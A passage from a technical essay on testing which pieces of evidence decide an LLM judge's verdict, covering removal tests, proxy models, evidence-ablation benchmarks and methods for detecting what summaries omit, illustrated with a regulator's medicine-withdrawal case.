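√(2 ln(2*n*/δ)/*M*).

For 1,000 reports, an error of at most 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound requires about 2,100 orders, or 2.1 million evaluations. Chen and colleagues can run many evaluations because they use a network of 3 million parameters in place of a language model, but the scores then describe that network rather than a language model.

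Patel and colleagues avoid removals by having a model rate each source's support once, then using simple arithmetic to convert the ratings to Shapley values. This took less than 6% of the tokens needed for an exact calculation by repeated removal. But the ratings measure support, so a biopsy report dropped from the summaries would still get credit for a withdrawal.

### From an old response to a new verdict

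AttriBoT, ContextCite and the sketching algorithm all measure how likely a fixed response remains after part of the input is removed. In a removal test on a layered judgment, the models write new summaries and a new verdict, so only some of these methods' savings apply.

Caching carries over fully, as long as the software reuses the internal calculations and draws a new answer each time. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, give the price of a call as

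(cached tokens × *c*ᵢₙ)/*f* + new tokens × *c*ᵢₙ + output tokens × *c*ₒᵤₜ,

where *c*ᵢₙ and *c*ₒᵤₜ are the prices per token and *f* is the discount factor, 2 for one of their models and 4 for another. Repetitions benefit the most. If the regulator runs the same first-layer call 20 times on 10,000 tokens and *f* is 4, the input costs as much as 57,500 tokens instead of 200,000. The later calls benefit less, because they read newly written summaries.

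Likelihoods also work well when the final judge answers in one word. The test uses the probability of "withdraw", and one call on a given set of summaries gives that probability exactly, while 20 runs would only estimate it. The regulator still has to regenerate the summaries several times.

The likelihood of the old response is much less useful if the judge explains its verdict before giving it. Suppose the stored explanation concludes that the biopsy settles the matter. After that sentence, "withdraw" is almost certain even if the investigator has deleted the biopsy from the judge's input. Scoring the explanation as well mostly measures how unlikely its wording is without the biopsy. The summaries have the same problem, since deleting any report makes a sentence about it less likely, whether or not the verdict depends on it.

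In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compared such leave-one-out likelihood scores with the answers models gave after the source passages were changed. They replaced a fact in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and repeated the question. A model that gave the false date had relied on the passages, and one that repeated the original date had relied on memory. The scores distinguished the two cases only weakly. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, they ranked a random pair of cases correctly 54 to 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages at the disputed word alone did better, averaging 79%. This supports scoring the verdict itself instead of the whole explanation, although whether a model relied on memory is a different question from whether its verdict flips.

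In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) also rank ContextCite below replay as evidence. ContextCite can show that an output depended on a source, but not that the task's outcome would have changed.

Lin and colleagues generate new answers to find a small set of sentences from which a model gives the same answer as from the full text. Deleting one sentence at a time until any further deletion would change the answer took over two hours on papers averaging 9,000 tokens, and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. Their method quickly finds a small set and then trims it, at a cost comparable to the original question's. Asking GPT-4o which sentences its answer came from was less reliable, since those sentences reproduced the answer only 74% of the time on average.

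Lin and colleagues find sets of evidence that are sufficient for an answer, but removing a member of such a set from the full record doesn't change the answer if the rest of the record contains a copy of it.

### What a proxy model can miss

The high correlations in *AttriBoT* are for models of the same family. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from four families on yes-or-no questions about short texts, removing one sentence at a time. For the median pair, one model's support for "yes" explained 72% of the variation in the other's (*r*² = 0.718), but the effects of removing sentences in one model explained only 45% of the variation in those effects in the other. The figure for removal effects was 83% even between two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, and 3% for the worst pair.

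The models' answers agree partly because both models are right. Chlenski and colleagues found an *r*² of 0.66 between an 8-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when they grouped the questions by which of the two answers was correct. A proxy that usually returns the regulator's verdict may therefore still depend on different reports.

Agreement with the original model's output is also a poor way to choose between proxies. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), the models that best reproduced an AI agent's actions were not consistently the best at identifying the sources behind them. Two Granite models reproduced a Qwen model's actions much less well than the Qwen model itself did, but ranked the sources better under the paper's method. The correct sources came from outside annotations, so the result shows that a different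 model can find relevant evidence, not that it shares the original model's mistakes.

Those mistakes are often what a regulator needs to find. If the real summariser drops the "not" from "not typical of drug damage", the report would have the opposite effect on a proxy that reads the sentence correctly. A proxy can also match the real model's effects but have a different margin, so that removing the same piece of evidence flips one model's verdict and not the other's.

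Pruning makes such errors permanent, because the real judge never tests a discarded report. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter proxy's top ten sources included 85% of those with unusually large effects. At that rate, the regulator would lose about one decisive report in seven. Before relying on a proxy's ranking, the regulator can run the real judge on a few dozen reports and compare the effects with the proxy's.

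### A budget for the medicine case

A regulator can combine these methods by screening the evidence with a few runs and keeping most of the runs for a short list. In the table, this list has 40 candidates, drawn from the groups whose removal changed the verdict most often, the reports that a proxy ranks highest, and a search for rare kinds of evidence such as biopsies.

| Step | Calls with evidence removed | Placebo calls |
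|---|---|---|
| Remove each branch, 20 runs | 10 × 1 × 20 = 200 | 20 |
| Remove each pair of branches, 20 runs | 45 × 1 × 20 = 900 | Same 20 |
| Remove each group, 10 runs | 100 × 2 × 10 = 2,000 | 200 |
| Remove each candidate, 42 runs | 40 × 3 × 42 = 5,040 | Up to 5,040 |
| Remove all candidates together, 20 runs | Up to 51 × 20 = 1,020 | Up to 1,020 |

The total is at most 15,440 calls, about 8% of the 198,000 needed to test every report. All these runs use the real summarisers and judge, so a proxy affects only which reports get onto the list.

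The regulator can vary the number of runs per candidate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes evaluations that stop early on easy items and collect more observations on difficult ones. The regulator should set the stopping rule in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces extra false flips.

The last step in the table is for candidates that matter only as a group. If removing all 40 reports flips the verdict but no single removal does, the regulator can narrow them down with delta debugging, an algorithm from software testing that *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies to the examples in a prompt. Here the algorithm would start by splitting the 40 reports in half and removing each half separately. If removing one half flips the verdict, the search continues within that half. Otherwise it splits the reports into smaller parts and tries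 removing each part alone, then everything except that part. The result is a flipping set. Reports that describe the same finding should stay together throughout the search.

Some reports outside the list may still be decisive. To check, the regulator can test a random 60 of the other 960. If none of them flips the verdict, the share of decisive reports among the 960 is probably below 5%, but that still allows for up to 47 of them. The sample can show that the screen works badly, but it can't rule out that the screen missed a single decisive biopsy report. Ruling that out would take the full 198,000 calls, and even those would test the reports only one at a time.

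## What a flip says about the evidence, and which items a summary should keep

Suppose the regulator's reruns show that removing one report reliably changes the verdict from "withdraw" to "keep". The report influenced this judge's verdict, but further reruns can't show whether it should have, because they all use the same judge.

An item is causally decisive if removing it flips the verdict of the judge under test. It is normatively decisive if removing it would flip the verdict of a competent judge who read the same record and applied the same threshold. An item can be either one without being the other.

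| | A competent judge's verdict would flip | A competent judge's verdict would not flip |
|---|---|---|
| **This judge's verdict flips** | A biopsy report that rules out the usual other causes | A relative's angry letter that blames the medicine but describes no test |
| **This judge's verdict does not flip** | A report that the injury returned when the patient restarted the medicine, which the judge treats as one more raised enzyme reading | A complaint about damaged packaging |

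A flip in the upper-right cell doesn't prove that the judge overrated the item. Suppose the judge and a liver specialist both give the biopsy report a weight of 0.9 in log-odds, but the judge's total is 0.4 and the specialist's is 3.0. With a threshold of 0, removing the report flips the judge's verdict but not the specialist's, because the two disagree about the other 999 reports. To find this out, the regulator has to ask the specialist for a probability with and without the report, since a verdict alone doesn't show the totals.

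### Verdicts that outlive their evidence

Fact-checking is a good place to look for evidence that should change a judge's verdict but doesn't, because the right verdict is known in advance to be "not enough information" once the text that settles a claim is gone. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a test based on this idea, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model reads a claim and a list of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again, repeating the process for four rounds.

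The full text either supports or refutes every claim in the test, so "not enough information" counts as an error throughout. A fall in accuracy after a deletion is therefore the desired result. If *a*ᵣ is the accuracy after *r* deletions, the three measures are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀,

end-state retention = 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀,

ideal offset = 1 − (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)/4.

All three measures equal 1 for a judge that gives up every verdict when its evidence is removed. The name of the second measure is confusing, since a high value means little of the accuracy remains. The table gives results in per cent for FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles.

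| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| The same Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| The same Llama, trained with REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

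After four rounds of deletions, the untrained Llama still had 32% of its original accuracy. Deng and colleagues attribute this mainly to knowledge from training. The results for the two small models, Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, fit that explanation. They kept 17 to 32% of their accuracy on two sets of claims checked against Wikipedia, which was probably in their training data, but only 3 to 7% on two sets of scientific and COVID-19 claims. The pattern is less clear in the larger models. Some verdicts may also have survived because the text still contained supporting sentences that the model had never cited.

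Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama more accurate, but its verdicts then barely depended on the evidence. Apparently, none of its training examples had "not enough information" as the correct answer, so it may simply have learned never to give that answer.

REAL, short for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, supplies the missing examples. The model sees each claim twice, once with the full text and once without the evidence, and the training minimises

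−log P(correct verdict and its evidence | full text) − log P("not enough information" | text without the evidence).

Before the evidence is removed, three other models search the text for further sentences that support the verdict, and a majority vote decides which to add to the evidence. Without this step, the shortened text might still settle the claim, and the model would be penalized in training for a correct answer. Llama trained only on FEVER had an immediate sensitivity of 92 to 96% on the other three datasets.

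This sensitivity can reduce accuracy. On climate claims with all the evidence present, the REAL model was right 75% of the time, compared with 84% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence for these claims consists of isolated sentences from several sources, and a model trained to withhold verdicts may do so too readily when support is scattered.

In the medicine case, a judge that remembers news coverage of the medicine's liver problems might order a withdrawal with or without the biopsy report. The removal test would correctly show that the report didn't decide the verdict, but that wouldn't mean the biopsy was weak evidence.

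### Evidence the judge has read and misweighed

Judges can also write down a piece of evidence and then rule as if it weren't there. In *Cherry-pick Override*, four judges assessed 150 claims for which a dataset's annotators had found substantial evidence on both sides. The instructions recommended a verdict of "conflicting" for such cases and gave three worked examples, but the judges still ruled for one side on 21 to 48% of the claims.

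In another condition, the judges first listed the items for and against each claim. GPT-5.6 Terra then gave 27 one-sided verdicts, 18 of them despite having listed items for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 23 of 33 one-sided verdicts, and two open-weight judges did it in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37. The median number of overridden items was two, so the opposing evidence was usually more than a single stray remark.

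One claim in the dataset was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges refuted the claim with an average confidence of 0.96. If an investigator deleted the qualification, the remaining evidence would all support the panel's verdict, so the verdict would almost certainly stay the same and the qualification would look dispensable. This case belongs in the lower-left cell of the table if the annotators were right to call the evidence conflicting, but no independent review has confirmed their labels.

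Measuring how far a judge misweighs evidence requires an outside standard. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses two standards, a ranking by expert biologists and the results of real experiments. Models read a hypothesis, for example that a drug raises the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells. They then saw up to 16 related results one at a time and stated a probability after each. The change in log-odds after each result is the weight the model gave it.

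For the drug hypotheses, the experts ranked results for the same drug in other cells highest, followed by results for drugs that work in the same way, results for other drugs in the same cells, a summary across all genes, and unrelated results. Every model gave too little weight to drugs that work in the same way, and every model not trained for the task gave too much weight to the summary across all genes. The model that followed the experts most closely had rank correlations with them of only 0.18 to 0.37 (1 is perfect agreement) across three fields of biology. Igoe and colleagues note that some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the experts' ranking.

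The experimental results avoid that problem. If a model weights results correctly, one that shifts its estimate by one unit of log-odds should also shift the actual log-odds that the hypothesis is true by one unit. For a Qwen model answering without reasoning, the actual shift was only 0.13 units, so the model overreacted by a factor of about eight. The figure was 0.89 for a version of the model trained for the task, and two leading commercial models fell in between. Another trained version made the best forecasts but reached only 0.41, so a judge can be accurate overall and still overreact to individual results.

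The effect of overreaction on a removal test depends on the threshold. If a judge starts at even odds and inflates every weight by the same factor, no total changes sign, so the same items are decisive at a threshold of 0.5. Only uneven errors, such as overrating summaries and underrating similar drugs, change which items are decisive at that threshold. At 0.9, uniform inflation can change them too. A figure of 0.41 means the weights are about 2.4 times too large. A record with a correct total of 1.2 (a probability of 0.77) would then get 2.9 (0.95), and the judge would order a withdrawal that a calibrated judge would refuse. Removing a biopsy report with a correct weight of 0.9 would flip the overreacting judge's verdict, but the calibrated judge would say "keep" with or without the report.

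Medical cases provide examples of both mismatches. Feng and colleagues marked the point in each case where the findings so far singled out one of ten diagnoses. For 318 cases, they added a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, in a strong and a weak version. Early in a case, the strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one. Even after the diagnosis was settled, it moved the models towards the wrong answer and made the right one less likely to rank first. Some loss of confidence may be reasonable at that stage, but a changed diagnosis would belong in the upper-right cell.

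The models also missed evidence that should have counted, because they answered too soon. Qwen3-8B gave a diagnosis before the marked point in 99.1% of cases, so the decisive finding usually came too late to affect its answer, and deleting it would have changed nothing. When Feng and colleagues delayed early answers until the marked point, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points across the models tested.

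### Relevant facts, rare facts and the balance between them

A summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone has reached a verdict. Two obvious rules are to keep the facts that bear on the decision and to keep the facts that few sources mention, since a summary will probably include the common ones anyway. Imel and colleagues built a benchmark, CrossProfile, to test both rules.

It contains 60 decisions like the choice of scanner supplier described earlier. Each has three options and twelve facts. Five facts help the right option, three are true but favour a rival, and four are irrelevant. Four AI agents share the facts in a scripted discussion. For each of these three groups of facts, either all four agents know every fact or only one agent knows each fact. That gives 2³ = 8 versions of every decision, or 480 tasks, and all eight versions use the same sentences. The number of agents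 who know a fact therefore varies independently of the fact's usefulness. A selection rule then fills a memory about 60% as long as the full list, and a model decides from that memory alone.

Keeping the rarest facts first gave an average accuracy of 64% with a small Qwen model and 63% with a small Llama, nearly the same as choosing facts at random. Accuracy was 90 to 97% when the helpful facts were rare and the misleading ones common, but only 18 to 40% when the misleading facts were the rare ones. In the medicine case, the rule would keep the biopsy report, but it would also keep a lone report that wrongly blames another drug.

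Putting relevant facts first did better on average, at 73% and 75%, about as well as keeping everything. But when misleading facts were common and both helpful and irrelevant ones were rare, it scored 20 to 22 points below the rarest-first rule with the two small models and 32 points below it with a DeepSeek model. Even with perfect relevance labels supplied by the researchers, it still scored 23 to 31 points lower, because misleading facts are relevant too.

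The balance of facts described earlier is what mattered. Once the researchers accounted for the right option's lead among the kept facts and for the tone of the irrelevant ones, the rule used to select the facts made no detectable difference. Selecting by relevance or rarity is an indirect way to get the balance right, and neither rule depends on which side a fact supports.

### What a removal test would select

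A removal test takes account of which side an item supports, which is the main argument for using it to decide what a summary keeps. The final judge never reads the full record, so a summary serves that judge well if it leads to the same verdict the full record would have. A removal test measures whether leaving out each item changes the verdict. The result also depends on how the item combines with the rest of the record.

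However, the rule can select nothing when it is applied to one fact at a time. The benchmark adds one point for each fact in favour of an option and subtracts one for each fact against it. The right supplier, Ostrava, has three facts in its favour and one against, so it scores 2. Its rival Hallum has two on each side and scores 0, and the third supplier also scores 0. Ostrava stays in front if any one fact is removed. At least two facts must be removed to produce a tie, and at least three to make Ostrava lose.

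Suppose the rule instead keeps every fact that belongs to any of the smallest groups whose removal makes the winner lose. It would keep the five facts that help Ostrava and drop the three that favour Hallum. The summary's scores would then be 3 for Ostrava and −2 for Hallum instead of 2 and 0. The choice would still be right, but the summary would make it look far more clear-cut than it was.

A better rule assesses the summary as a whole. Among all the sets of facts *K* that fit the available space, it chooses one that minimises

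|P(*v* | *K*) − P(*v* | *E*)|,

where *v* is the verdict and *E* the full record. This preserves the strength of the case as well as the winner. It is still a narrow standard. Ostrava's clean leakage tests and its four-hour repair times alone give scores of 2, 0 and 0, the same as all twelve facts. A summary of those two facts would satisfy the rule while omitting price, one of the hospital's three criteria.

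### Objections to keeping what is decisive

The most practical objection is that applying the rule means testing the full record before summarising it. Testing all 1,000 reports takes about 198,000 model calls, while the original judgment took 111. A regulator that could run that many calls for every medicine would have little need for summaries. Regulators can instead test a sample of past cases, find which kinds of evidence flip verdicts, and list those kinds in the summariser's instructions. The list should help, because models in the court-case experiment omitted far less when they extracted listed items one by one. But this approach misses kinds of evidence that haven't come up before.

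A wrong first verdict does more damage, because the rule would then preserve the evidence for the error. This danger is realistic because, in the version of CrossProfile where only the misleading facts were common, the two small models chose correctly only 54% and 56% of the time when given all twelve facts. If a model had wrongly chosen Hallum, a search for the facts behind that choice would keep the three misleading ones and drop the five that could correct it. Ranking items by the size of their effect in either direction reduces the danger, since the summary then also keeps the strongest evidence against the verdict. Ranking doesn't help with evidence that the judge gives no weight, such as the mask qualification. For that evidence, the regulator needs a specialist's view of what should count.

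Forty weak items, such as reports of tiredness, may decide a case together even though none of them matters alone. Testing them one at a time would let the summariser drop them all, but removing them together can reveal their combined effect. The summary doesn't have to describe each one, since "forty reports of tiredness, none with a liver test" keeps most of their weight.

Later questions may depend on other facts, and the rule has no good way to handle this. Suppose the medicine stays on the market and the regulator must decide a year later whether pregnant patients can take it. A report that played no part in the first decision might settle the second. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, call this problem the write-before-query barrier, because a system writes its summary before it knows what anyone will ask. In their example, an AI assistant shortens "severe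 peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences" and later has to say whether a snack is safe. On one set of questions about long conversations, four summary-based memory systems failed 14.7 to 23.3% of the time because they had lost evidence that was in the original text. Running removal tests for several foreseeable questions would identify more facts to keep, but it can't cover questions nobody has thought of.

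### Near-decisive items, links to sources and audits

One precaution is to keep items that are nearly decisive. With a margin of 1.7, removing a report that weighs 0.9 doesn't flip the verdict. If a hospital later retracts another report of the same weight, the margin falls to 0.8, and removing the first report would then flip the verdict. Keeping every item that weighs at least half the margin allows for one such change.

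Links from each summary to its sources help answer questions nobody foresaw. Zhu and colleagues built a memory system, TierMem, that stores the original text alongside the summaries. For each question, a small model reads the relevant summaries and decides whether they are enough to answer it. If not, the system follows the summaries' links to the original pages. TierMem answered 85.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.5% from summaries alone and 87.3% when it always consulted the originals. It used 54.1% fewer input tokens than always reading the originals, or about 46% fewer counting the tokens used to decide.

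The weak point is deciding when to consult the original text. The small model sent 39% of all questions to the original text, but these included only 71.7% of the questions that needed it. In the medicine case, a summary that omits the biopsy may give a judge no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Links are therefore most useful when the summary hints at what they lead to ("one case with a tissue examination").

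Sampled audits don't depend on such hints. An auditor picks some of the original reports, checks whether the summaries include their findings, and gives any missing findings to the final judge to see whether the verdict changes. A random sample works well for finding common faults, but if only one of the 1,000 reports is a biopsy report, a random sample of 100 has a one in ten chance of including it. The auditor should therefore deliberately include rare and serious kinds of report.

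### Finding what a summary left out

Model judges detect errors much better than omissions, which is a problem when one is used for an audit. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also tests ways to improve this on single clinical notes, where the judge has no intact version for comparison. Under the original scoring rules, the best ordinary design that gives a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, barely better than chance. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation within the same computing limits didn't produce usable detection.

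Breaking the task into small checks helped. A series of calls that first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure and more room for reasoning flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. Both methods still missed most omissions, and both failed when the fact omitted from one place also appeared elsewhere in the note. In the intact notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

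Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for omissions by changing the source instead of reading the summary. They replace one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, for example "three quarters of primary schools" with "two thirds", and leave the summary as it is. A model then calculates

ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If the summary states the fact, the alteration should make its wording less likely. If the summary omits the fact, the difference should be small. Likelihood scores were a poor guide to verdicts because they react to any sentence about a deleted report, but here that reaction is what the test needs.

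The researchers made 80 pairs of summaries that differed only in whether they included a chosen fact. With up to three alterations per fact, the scores from four models ranked an incomplete summary above a complete one 76–83% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The best method that didn't alter the source reached 64%. When the researchers assigned the alterations to the wrong facts, the result fell to 53–55%, so the test responds to the particular fact.

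Rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning also affected the scores, and after the researchers subtracted that effect, the ranking was right only 59 to 62% of the time. A summary that rephrases the biopsy finding could therefore appear to have left it out.

COVERAGE-TRACE checks one chosen fact at a time and doesn't help choose which fact to check. Removal tests on past cases can suggest which kinds of facts to check, but they will miss any kind that the judge habitually ignores. A liver specialist would have to add those, such as an injury that returned when the patient restarted the medicine.
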